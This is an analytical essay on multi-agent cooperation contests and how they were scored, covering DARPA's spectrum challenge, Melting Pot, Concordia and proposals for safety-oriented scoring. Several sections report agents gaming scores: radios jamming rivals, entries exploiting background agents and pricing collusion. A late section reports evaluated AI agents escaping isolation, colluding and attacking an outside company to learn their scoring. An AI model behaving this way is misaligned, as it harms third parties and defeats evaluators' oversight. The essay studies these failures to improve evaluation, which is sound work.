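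*Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes the test bed, which linked 128 real radios through equipment that imitated terrain, distance and movement. In the first event in 2017, up to three networks of five radios shared the band. By 2018, up to five networks and 50 radios shared it. One radio in each network had a wired connection to the other networks, so the networks could exchange information about their use of the band without using any of it.

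How much of the radio band a network should use depended on how close the other networks were. *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (Kurien, 2018) describes scenarios in which the networks began far apart, where each could use the whole band without interfering with the others, and then moved together until they had to divide it. A network that always limited its use would waste capacity in the first phase. In one 2017 match, two networks avoided interfering with each other as they converged, but both interfered with the third.

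The 2018 event measured the benefit of sharing directly, which a ranking can't do. According to RCR Wireless, each team's radios first played a match with a fixed 5 MHz of their own, alongside four other networks. The organisers then removed the divisions, and the team had to beat its earlier performance in the shared band. DARPA gave full prizes of $750,000 to six of the eight top-scoring teams, and half prizes to four more that also met the criterion (DARPA, 2019).

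### A score tied to the weakest network

Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind third-placed Zylinium, gives the clearest account of the 2019 scoring in its final report, *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020). The organisers gave each network streams of data to deliver, each with a required speed, a maximum delay and a point value. Once a network had met a stream's requirements for a set number of seconds in a row, it earned that stream's points every second until it missed a requirement, which restarted the count.

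These points weren't yet the score. Each second, the organisers compared all the networks with a threshold:

- If every network's points were above the threshold, each network scored its own points.
- Otherwise, every network scored the points of the lowest network.

Suppose the threshold is 20 and network A is using so much of the band that E can hardly transmit:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
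| Points when A is greedy | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points when A makes room for E | 35 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 22 |
| Score | 35 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 22 |

A raises its own score from 10 to 35 by giving up 15 points' worth of traffic. Vanderbilt University (2019), whose team came second, describes the rule more loosely, saying that nobody earned points if one network hogged the band. Under the rule in the Zylinium report, all the networks score zero only if the weakest one gets nothing.

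The rule makes helping the weakest network worthwhile for everyone, but only up to the threshold. Once E is at 22, A gains nothing by helping it further, and would lose nothing by taking spectrum from B, C and D until they too were barely above 20. The rule therefore guarantees a minimum and leaves the rest to competition, rather than rewarding social welfare.

The final round weakened even this guarantee. In earlier rounds, a team's score was its total over all its matches, so five networks that lowered one another's scores would fall behind the teams in other matches. In the final round, the five remaining teams played in every match, and a team's points depended on its rank in the match. If one network fell below the threshold, all five got the same score and the match was a draw. A draw at 10 points each was now no worse than a draw at 40, and for a network about to finish last, a draw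 was better than letting the match continue normally.

### How the radios behaved

Zylinium had designed its network to use only as much of the band as it needed, even if that meant a lower score when other networks took more than they needed. In practice matches before the final, the team saw rivals taking more than their share and concluded that the scoring rewarded this and "even outright jamming", so it added two aggressive modes. One used much more of the band than the network needed, to disrupt the other networks. The other had several of the team's radios transmit at once, which strengthened its own signals and increased interference for its rivals.

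The network normally became aggressive when the lowest reported score was above 75% of the threshold, and it backed off when that score dropped again. While aggressive, it avoided the frequencies of the weakest networks and ignored requests from networks above the threshold. In one practice match on a 20 MHz band, it went back and forth between using 7 MHz and 17 MHz. A rival did much the same but took longer to back off. One would expect the scoring rule to encourage this behavior, which protects the weakest network just enough and takes spectrum from the rest.

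Zylinium's restraint depended on the scores that other networks reported about themselves. During the same match, one rival stopped reporting, and Zylinium's network treated it as no longer taking part. A network could also have reported a falsely low score to make its rivals hold back, although the qualification tests covered score reporting.

Embedded Intelligence Research attributes Zylinium's third place mainly to realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. This is a losing team's explanation, and it doesn't establish how much jamming took place in the final. The account of Zylinium's own actions is more credible, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

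The official account is much more favorable. DARPA (2019) reports that GatorWings, from the University of Florida, beat Vanderbilt's MarmotE by one point, and quotes the program manager, Paul Tilghman, praising the top three teams for "skillfully collaborating" with their competitors' radios. Both accounts could be right, since the rule rewarded a kind of collaboration in which networks protected the weakest rival and crowded the others.

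The contest showed that networks built by different teams can coordinate when they have a shared language for it. Zylinium tested its network with and without the part of its program that took account of other networks' announcements, and reports that the networks together did far better with it on. It illustrates this with a single comparison, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The company also had five copies of its network share a band with an older radio system that came on and off, and all five passed the threshold without disturbing that system. But copies follow the same conventions, so this is much weaker evidence about cooperation between different teams' networks.

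### Hanabi and human partners

The 2018 Hanabi competition had two tracks, one in which an agent played with copies of itself and one in which it played with unfamiliar agents. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few, limited hints. Skilled players use conventions that let a hint about one card also imply something about another, but a partner with different conventions will misread the hint.

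The 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses Hanabi to test whether agents can adapt to human conventions. Entrants' agents play with models trained on records of human games, because the models are cheaper and more consistent than human partners. The organisers keep these models on their own server and have released only a small set of human games, so entrants can't simply train against the test partners. How well the results apply to human partners still depends on how closely the models play like people, particularly when their partner does something unusual.

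### When the team itself changes

Even in a drop-in game, the robots are supposed to stay the same from start to finish. The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) runs contests in which agents come and go, new tasks appear, or the agents' abilities change during play. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, describe four tracks:

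| Track | What the agents do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | Fight spreading fires with limited supplies | Available agents, fires |
| Bonus wildfire (new in 2026) | The same | Also how much suppressant agents can carry and how far they can reach |
| Cybersecurity | Defend a network's computers against scripted attackers | Attackers and defenders |
| Ride-sharing | Drive passengers to their destinations | Passengers |

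Eleven teams registered in 2025, and four submitted final entries, all in the wildfire or cybersecurity tracks. In the wildfire track, the best entries did about as well as the organisers' best rule of thumb. Zana Cyber won the cybersecurity track with a weighted scoring method that spent more time monitoring computers and less time patching them than the organisers' programs did.

In 2026 eight teams registered and only one, DLC, submitted a final entry. It competed in the ride-sharing track, which had received no entries the year before. DLC's program planned routes for all the drivers together and made a new plan whenever a passenger appeared. Patino and colleagues compared it with simple programs of their own over 213 simulated episodes:

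| Program | Passengers delivered | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLC | 13.6 | 24.1 | 34.9 |
| Best greedy program | 15.4 | 25.5 | 12.1 |
| Best first-come, first-served program | 10.8 | 39.7 | 14.2 |
| Random choices | 7.4 | 31.3 | 48.6 |

Patino and colleagues emphasise that DLC delivered nearly as many passengers as the best greedy program and kept waits short. But the greedy program delivered 13% more passengers, and its passengers took an average of 37.6 units of simulated time from request to arrival, compared with 59.0 for DLC's. DLC won the track because the organisers' programs weren't eligible to win. The organisers had not published how they would weigh deliveries against waiting and riding time, and they recommend doing so in future.

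The 2026 result also is not evidence of how well different teams' agents cooperate, since a single program planned for every driver. A contest that tests this needs enough teams to enter, and it may not attract them if entry is voluntary. The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge paid more than $17 million in prizes. RoboCup had no such money, but in 2014 and 2015 it required every team in the league to enter the drop-in games, and Genter and colleagues doubt that the games would have succeeded otherwise.

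## What did the Melting Pot and Concordia contests find?

The 2023 Melting Pot contest and the 2024 Concordia contest tried to score cooperation directly. Both were part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Their sponsors were Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Agents in Melting Pot moved around small video-game worlds, while Concordia's language-model agents talked and acted in text-based stories.

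### A definition and a score

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and many kinds of partner. This adapts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. It excludes agents that succeed by exploiting their partners and agents that help everyone else but fail at their own task.

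The contest's score measured only how well an entrant's own agents did. The organisers expected high-scoring agents to improve social welfare too, because they chose scenarios in which they thought selfish agents would do badly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, agents would have to cooperate to get a high return, for example by punishing defectors or by settling on an outcome that is good for everyone. A high score is evidence of cooperation only if that is true.

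### The Melting Pot protocol

Each test scenario has two parts. The substrate is the physical world: the map, the objects and the rules. The background agents are the organisers' own agents, which live in that world. The entrant's agents, called focal agents, join them, and the score for the scenario is

per-capita focal return = total return of the focal agents ÷ number of focal agents.

The contest used four substrates:

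| Substrate | Players | The dilemma | One of the public scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but players earn points only by eating apples | Focal agents are the majority, and the visitors never clean |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, then play a round with someone they meet | Focal agents visit partners that stop cooperating for good after one defection |
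| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if one color dominates, but players prefer different colors | Focal agents visit a population that plants red berries |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players claim walls for points, and can break into other rooms and remove players for the rest of the game | An aggressive agent visits the focal agents |

In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Testing both makes it harder to succeed with a strategy that works only when few agents use it. A single visitor to Clean Up can just eat apples while the residents clean. If the same agent controls most of the players, little cleaning gets done and the apples stop growing. Entrants didn't know how many copies of their agent would be in a scenario, so they had to prepare for both cases.

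The organizers trained the background agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for particular behaviors, and used short scripts to combine these behaviors. For instance, one agent in Clean Up cleaned only while other players were cleaning.

Entrants could train on the four substrates as much as they liked, so Melting Pot tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar partners in a familiar environment. It doesn't test how agents perform in unfamiliar environments.

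### How well did the entries do?

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst of a set of existing baseline agents and 1 matched the best.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios | 20 | 23 | 8 |
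| Final | All 51 held-out scenarios | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond the high score* that eight of the weaker submissions played only 20 episodes in the final. The 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams barely overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the results. Luck therefore had much less influence on this ranking than on a RoboCup knockout.

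But the 51 held-out scenarios used in the final evaluation were not entirely new to the teams. During the ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of them. They couldn't see the code for those scenarios, but they could keep any change to their agents that raised the score. The other 39 were new to them, although the organisers had built all 51 as variations on the public scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the public and held-out scenarios were more alike than they had intended.

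### A hand-coded winner

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate. The organisers had expected entrants to train their agents instead.

In Territory: Rooms, each of its agents began by turning and firing the wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbor didn't perform the same sequence, the agent treated it as a background player. The focal agents then took over walls that background players had claimed, stayed out of range of those players' weapons, and attacked when they could. They also tracked when a background player had last fired, so they could attack before it could fire again.

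In Clean Up, the focal agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the rest became full-time apple pickers. A cleaner left to eat apples if it had seen enough other players in the water during the last 20 steps, so the focal agents cleaned less when background agents were cleaning.

These openings resemble the signal that Southampton's prisoner's dilemma programs used to recognise each other, although a Melting Pot entry only had to distinguish copies of itself from the organisers' agents.

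Other teams had the same idea. A team called rookie, which combined learning with hand-written strategies, wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate weakly or defect against background players. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned for its agents to recognise each other by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but a mix-up between the codes for red and blue spoiled the plan. MeltingTeam, which also used reinforcement learning, thought it was ideal to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone instead, but only because they couldn't easily tell from the images which players were their own.

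### Did a high Melting Pot score mean cooperation?

Trivedi and colleagues found that background agents often did badly when they shared a scenario with high-scoring focal agents. The problem was worst with hand-coded entries. In one recorded game of Territory: Rooms, two focal agents worked together to eliminate the only background agent and then divided the territory peacefully.

An example with invented numbers shows why the score rewarded this. Suppose the territory is worth 90 points over a game, and fighting uses up time worth 6 points:

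| | Each of the two focal agents | Background agent | Social welfare | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three share | 30 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| The focal agents remove the third player | 42 | 0 | 84 | 42 |

Removing the third player lowers social welfare and raises the contest score by 40%.

The descriptions of the public scenarios show that there were other cases like this. In at least five of the 22, the background agents are altruistic, cooperate unconditionally or do nothing. An agent scores higher by defecting against an unconditional cooperator than by cooperating with it. The organisers had limited the contest to scenarios in which an agent could do well while promoting social welfare, but their argument depends on a stronger condition, that an agent could do well only by promoting it.

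The score did reward some cooperation. When focal agents were in the majority, they had to share the cleaning or go without food, and in the prisoner's dilemma they lost points whenever they defected against each other. MeltingTeam found that its agents generally earned more in the prisoner's dilemma by always cooperating than by always defecting.

The results of Marlshmallows, the winning entry, support this. Its agents preferred to collect red resources in the prisoner's dilemma, and the description of another entry shows that red stood for defecting. Marlshmallows had the lowest estimated ability in that substrate of the eight entries the organisers analysed in detail. It probably lost points there for defecting and made up for them in other substrates.

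According to Trivedi and colleagues, the top two teams did very well in a few substrates and severely underperformed in others. These teams could still rank highest because the organisers averaged scores across substrates, much as HuroCup's organisers add up a robot's scores over many events.

Tešić and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios labelled as requiring none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the labels, which the researchers want to refine. Still, several of them had helped run the contest, so they had little reason to look for faults in its ranking.

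The evidence against the organisers' original assumption is strong. A high score showed that an agent worked well with copies of itself and gained a lot from strangers, but not that the strangers were better off. Trivedi and colleagues describe the entries that beat the baselines as progress towards more cooperatively intelligent agents. By their own definition, that claim needs evidence about social welfare as well as the focal agents' returns.

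### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons:

- Hand-coded agents fitted themselves to the focal score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and hadn't allowed for people who would program the difference in.
- Ranking teams on each substrate separately would have stopped them from winning on the strength of a few. More varied test scenarios would also have helped.
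- Using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behavior.

The explanation in the first lesson is too favourable to learning agents. MeltingTeam wanted to treat the two groups differently but couldn't get its agents to recognise them, while rookie managed it in Territory: Rooms with a hand-written opening. The learned entries were probably less exploitative because exploitation was hard to learn. Better learners would have the same incentive to exploit and would find it easier to learn how, so banning hand-written rules wouldn't solve the problem.

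The recording from Clean Up is harder to judge. Some background agents would start cleaning once they saw a focal agent clean. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, cleaned enough to get the background agents started, and then ate apples for the rest of the game. Trivedi and colleagues say the outcome isn't necessarily antisocial. Everyone may have had plenty of apples, and the total for all seven players might look good. But the background agents were left to do the cleaning, and only a measure of how the players divided the work and rewards would show that.

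### Concordia: the same idea in words

The next contest kept the division into substrates, focal agents and background agents, but replaced moving figures with characters in a story. In Concordia, an agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it will try to do. A language model called the game master then determines what happens, like the person running a tabletop role-playing game. Another model-based component turns the outcome into a score.

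Entrants wrote code around an existing model rather than training one. The code could store memories, do calculations, and break a decision into a series of questions for the model. Every entry in the final evaluation ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers limited how often an agent could call it. Smith and colleagues explain that this kept richer teams from winning by using a stronger model. It also means that differences in rank come from the entrants' code or from chance.

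The organisers gave each character a life history that the entrant didn't know in advance, so an agent had to be able to play many different people. There were five substrates, which the organisers labelled before the contest with the abilities they expected each to test:

| Substrate | Situation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
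| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favorites try to end up in the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for better pay or go to work and earn their wage | Discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation |
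| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |

Smith and colleagues tried to make scores better reflect cooperation by selecting "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent should do well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. They also included some uncooperative background agents in the final evaluation to test whether entries could adapt to them.

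Their paper describes the score in two ways. The main text bases it on the proportion of agents in the scenario that play cooperative strategies together, while the appendix bases it on each agent's own returns. These measures can conflict. If enough workers strike to win a raise, one who keeps working gets the raise and is also paid during the strike, so that worker has the best return but leaves fewer people cooperating. The appendix says that defecting "typically" reduced an agent's own performance, which allows for exceptions like this.

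### What the Concordia results show

The contest's 197 participants made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. It used 14 held-out scenarios, which changed the time, place and number of players but kept the same five substrates.

The agents' average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the theoretical maximum. They averaged almost 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most. The paper reports a standard error of 0.005 for the overall average, which greatly understates the uncertainty about how agents would do in other situations. If the scenario averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for a sample of 14 scenarios is about 0.05. An average of 0.426 also doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time, because even a perfect cooperator may be unable to score 1 with difficult partners.

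Comparison with the organisers' preset "rational" agent is more informative, since that agent faced the same scenarios as the entries. Only five entries did significantly better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary from March 2025, reports that 15 entries ranked above the highest baseline. This is compatible with the lower figure because the rational agent came 16th of 26 by Elo, and most of the leads over it were small enough to be due to chance.

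For the last stage, the best entries played with one another. The paper says in some places that there were five finalists and in others that there were six. Its tables list six agents, five of which are entries and one of which is the rational agent:

| Agent | Elo rank in the first stage, of 26 | Elo rank in the last stage | Rank in the last stage under the three voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
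| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground with the other characters while taking its own expected profit into account. Its final Elo rating was 102 points above the rational agent's, a modest advantage that corresponds to an expected score of 64% against that agent.

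Elo and the voting rules agreed on the top three, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign of robust cooperative behavior. But the methods all used the same matches, so their agreement shows only that the top three didn't depend on how the organisers combined the match results.

The methods also disagreed about the first stage, which determined the finalists. The fifth and sixth entries were only four Elo points apart. The agent that eventually finished third would have come sixth under iterated maximal lotteries and missed the final. The eventual winner would have come eighth under ranked pairs.

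In2ai_megamind had the sharpest reversal. It led the first stage, where the organisers had written the partners, but had the lowest Elo rating of the six agents in the last stage, where it met the other strong entries. It chose among several "expert" personalities according to how its opponents had behaved. That may have suited the organisers' characters better than other entrants' agents, though with so few agents in the last stage, the reversal could also be chance.

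### Which abilities were the agents missing?

Smith and colleagues found that the average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled with persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behavior or coordination. They conclude that agents struggle when a scenario demands these abilities, and that the contest therefore measured what it was meant to.

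Labelling the tasks in advance was good practice because it kept the organisers from fitting the labels to the results. But five substrates are too few to separate the effects of eight labels. Haggling is the only substrate without the persuasion label, so the effect of persuasion is hard to distinguish from any other difference between Haggling and the other four. Convention following appears only in Reality Show, and coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination. A low score in Pub Coordination could come from any of those three, or from a maximum that is hard to reach.

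To attribute a low score to persuasion, the organisers would need pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether an agent has to persuade someone.

They also estimated a profile of abilities for each entry. Persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the rational agent, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. The problem with the labels also affects these profiles. For some entries, the model used to estimate the profiles predicted new scores less accurately than guessing the entry's average.

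### Overfitting, weak models and programming skill

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues say entrants may have fitted their agents to the public scenarios. That is plausible, since teams could submit once a day and closely followed the leaderboard. But scores could also have dropped because the final scenarios were harder, or because teams had kept versions that had scored well by luck. The paper doesn't give figures for the drop. Some entrants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest.

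The language model was a more basic problem. Agents lost track of their task and often said one thing and then did another. An agent that promises to join a strike and then goes to work may be selfish, or its small model may have failed to keep track of the promise. The score is the same either way, so we can learn little from 0.426 about how willing an agent was to cooperate. The organisers acknowledge that these failures limited what they could learn.

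Skill at building agents probably mattered too. In a survey of 20 teams after the contest, those that rated their programming skills higher tended to finish higher, with a correlation of magnitude 0.81. Those that claimed to know more game theory did slightly worse, if anything. Self-ratings aren't very reliable, especially from teams that may have already known their results, but it makes sense that working code was an advantage.

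### Did Concordia avoid Melting Pot's problem?

Some entrants tried similar tricks. An agent called Secret AIgent could detect copies of itself to cooperate with them, and another called Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it had found copies of itself. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo in the first stage. Recognising copies seems to have helped much less than in Melting Pot, perhaps because a small language model couldn't do it reliably. peace_agent's designers described the contest as zero-sum, and their agent tried to manipulate opponents by repeating altered versions of the opponents' statements. The published rankings don't list an agent by that name, so it isn't clear whether this worked.

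Some evidence suggests that cooperative agents did better. Smith and colleagues had a language model read the records and rate agents from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher returns tended to get higher ratings. But a model may rate a successful negotiator as fair because the negotiation ended well. The paper doesn't report what happened to the background agents, which was the check that exposed the problem in Melting Pot. Concordia's choice of scenarios makes its score a more plausible measure of cooperation than Melting Pot's, but nobody has shown that the partners of high-scoring agents were better off.

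### Are the results still current?

Both sets of results come from old systems. The Melting Pot entries were hand-written rules or fairly small networks that their designers trained for four games. Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem, but that was in 2024. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the Concordia scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

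Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either contest with models from 2025 or 2026. A fair rerun of Concordia would change only the focal agents' model and keep the same scenarios, background agents, game master and software version. The contest used version 1.8.9, and the Cooperative AI Foundation announced version 2.0 in August 2025. *MindGames* (2026) describes a 2025 NeurIPS competition that also tested language-model agents but used different games.

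*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. The researchers gave eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, a related game in which apples grow back more slowly the fewer are left nearby. Five agents played each game five times in a row on the same map, for up to 400 steps each time. They couldn't talk to one another, but could keep notes between games. The researchers also hid some of the rules. In Clean Up, for example, agents had to experiment to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste.

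Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest when all five agents ran on the same model. Its return in Clean Up jumped after the first game and stayed high. Several other models' returns peaked in the second game and then declined, and fewer and fewer agents cleaned. In Commons Harvest, every team eventually used up all the apples. Even the strongest model, which wrote about the dilemma explicitly in its notes, ended up exhausting the apples or being exploited.

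The researchers also mixed five different models in one group. In Clean Up, a single cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but reduced its own return by doing so. A score based on each agent's own return would penalise that agent for providing the public good. In Commons Harvest, one restrained agent couldn't save the apples because the others ate what it left.

These results come from only three versions of each game, and the hidden rules make those versions harder than the originals. The results can't show whether a 2026 model would beat the Melting Pot winner or score above 0.426 in Concordia. But confusion about the rules is unlikely to be the only cause of the failures in Commons Harvest, since Guo and colleagues found that learning more of the rules often raised returns without reliably sustaining cooperation.

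## How could a contest score cooperative AI for safety?

Contests that score cooperation mostly measure how much agents gain by working together. For safety, it also matters whether those gains harm anyone else and how bad the worst outcomes are.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
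|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two drivers follow different rules for letting an ambulance pass |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off | Users of a lake catch so many fish that the stock collapses |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they shouldn't | Rival sellers keep their prices high |

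For failures to coordinate, they ran an experiment in which they trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the US, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. For conflict, they cite a test called GovSim, where models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

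Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want. A contest that tests only whether teammates coordinate would therefore miss the failures least likely to go away as models improve.

### Agents that cooperated against an evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

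Some of the agents that attacked the company risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In a game like Clean Up, organisers hope to see this kind of behavior, because one agent gives something up and the others benefit. A score based on the agents' own returns could have rated it highly, because the company wasn't a player and harm to it wouldn't have lowered the score.

The numbers are approximate because METR relied heavily on AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The agents' motive is also inferred from what they wrote. But an entry in any contest can benefit from finding out how the scoring works, and a capable entry may now be able to use that information.

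### Three entries and three scoring rules

Suppose a contest has four focal agents and two background agents in each game, and three entries get these invented results:

| Entry | Each focal agent | Each background agent | Total for all six | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 44 | 2 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 48 | 8 |
| Z | 13 | 0 | 52 | 0 |

If organisers rank the entries by focal return, the order is Z, X, Y. Melting Pot used this rule, which an entrant can game by taking points from the background agents.

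Ranking by the total gives Z, Y, X. Z still wins because its four focal agents gain 20 points compared with Y's, while the two background agents lose only 16. An entry can therefore raise the total by harming a few players, as long as the others gain even slightly more than those players lose. The result also depends on how many copies of the entry are playing. If there were two focal and four background agents, each earning the same return as before, Z's total would be 26 and Y's would still be 48.

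Pareto efficiency doesn't help rank the three outcomes. Moving from any one to another makes somebody worse off, so none counts as a conflict compared with the other two.

For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the total of all players' returns, but they mention two alternatives. Nash welfare multiplies the returns together. It ranks Y first, but it gives Z a score of zero, the same as an entry that left all six players with nothing. Rawlsian welfare counts only the worst-off player's return, and it ranks Y first, X second and Z third.

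The worst-off player's return is harder to raise by exploitation, but an entry may do well on this measure without cooperating. Suppose each player can collect 6 points alone. An entry whose agents ignore everyone else then gives all six players 6 points each, which puts it ahead of X and Z. It would also beat an entry that gave each focal agent 12 points and each background agent 5, even though that entry's total is 58 and its own is only 36.

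Organisers could instead set a pass mark, such as a minimum of 6 for every agent, and rank the entries that pass by their totals. Y would then beat the idle entry by 48 to 36. But an entry that gave its focal agents 10 and the background agents exactly 6 would beat Y with 52. It would keep all the benefits of cooperation for its own side, much as the radio networks in DARPA's contest could protect the weakest network up to the threshold and no further.

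Whether that is a fault depends on the contest's purpose. The background agents get no share of the gains, but they are no worse off than they would be alone. For a safety contest, preventing harm seems more important than dividing the gains evenly, so it is reasonable to require entries to reach a pass mark and then score them on the total. The pass mark itself is difficult to set.

### Harm compared with what?

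One way to set it is to run each scenario again with a reference program in place of the entry. The harm to a background agent is then

harm = reference return − actual return,

or zero if the agent did better than in the reference run.

The choice of reference program can change the verdict. Suppose the background agents depend on other players' work, as they do in Clean Up, and entry X leaves them with 2 points each:

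| Reference program | Background agent's return with it | Verdict on X |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 | No harm |
| Does a normal share of the work | 6 | Harm of 4 |
| Works only for others | 8 | Harm of 6 |

A reference program that does nothing makes almost any entry look harmless, while one that works only for others makes an ordinary entry look harmful just for being less generous. A program that takes a normal share is probably the best reference, but organisers would have to define a normal share and publish the definition before the contest. They could also report harm relative to several reference programs.

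*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) includes many programs that could serve this purpose. The benchmark has 20 environments where each agent repeatedly chooses a single number, such as how much to cooperate. Along with learning agents, it provides 101 programs that always cooperate at a fixed level and seven based on game theory. The main study trained 16 learning methods seven times in every environment under each of three reward rules, for a total of 6,720 runs costing $10,500. Reference runs in such simple environments would be cheap, especially since organisers could use the same ones for every entry, but they would cost more in scenarios played by language models.

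Organisers should calculate harm separately for each background agent. If one gets 12 points and the other gets nothing, their average is still 6, which hides the harm to the second. Organisers should also average each agent's returns over many games before subtracting. Otherwise, a harmless entry would build up a harm score from its unlucky games, because the formula doesn't count the lucky ones.

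Small harms would be hard to detect even then. If a background agent's return has a standard deviation of 3 points across games, and organisers play 80 games with the entry and 80 with the reference, the standard error of the difference in mean return is about 0.47 points. A drop of 4 points would be obvious, but a measured drop of half a point could easily be due to chance.

### People outside the game

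Counting the background agents' returns in the score doesn't protect anyone outside the game. Suppose four focal and two background agents are rival sellers of a product that costs 5 to make. Customers buy 60 units at a price of 6, and 6 fewer units for each increase of 1 in the price. They gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid.

| | Price of 6 | Price of 8 |
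|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 60 | 48 |
| Profit of each seller | 10 | 24 |
| Profit of all six sellers | 60 | 144 |
| Customers' gain | 300 | 192 |
| Sellers and customers together | 360 | 336 |

If the sellers move to the higher price together, the focal return, the sellers' total and the worst-off seller's return all rise by 140%. The background agents also benefit, so comparing their returns with those in a reference run at the lower price shows no harm to them. Only a score that includes the customers shows a loss.

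Besides simulating the customers, organisers should report each group's result separately. In a different market, a high price might gain the sellers slightly more than the customers lost, and adding the two results would make that price look like an improvement.

Organisers of a simulated market know the costs and can calculate the competitive price, which is an important advantage over studying a real market. Hammond and colleagues think the German figures strongly suggest collusion, but margins alone can't rule out other explanations, such as the algorithms being better at predicting demand.

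High prices in a contest could also come from poor judgement rather than collusion. To distinguish the two, the contest could add a seller that cuts its price once. Colluding sellers have a reason to punish the cut and then return to the high price, whereas sellers that have misjudged the market do not. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, also maintains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma through brief retaliation followed by forgiveness, so it could keep a group of sellers' prices high in the same way.

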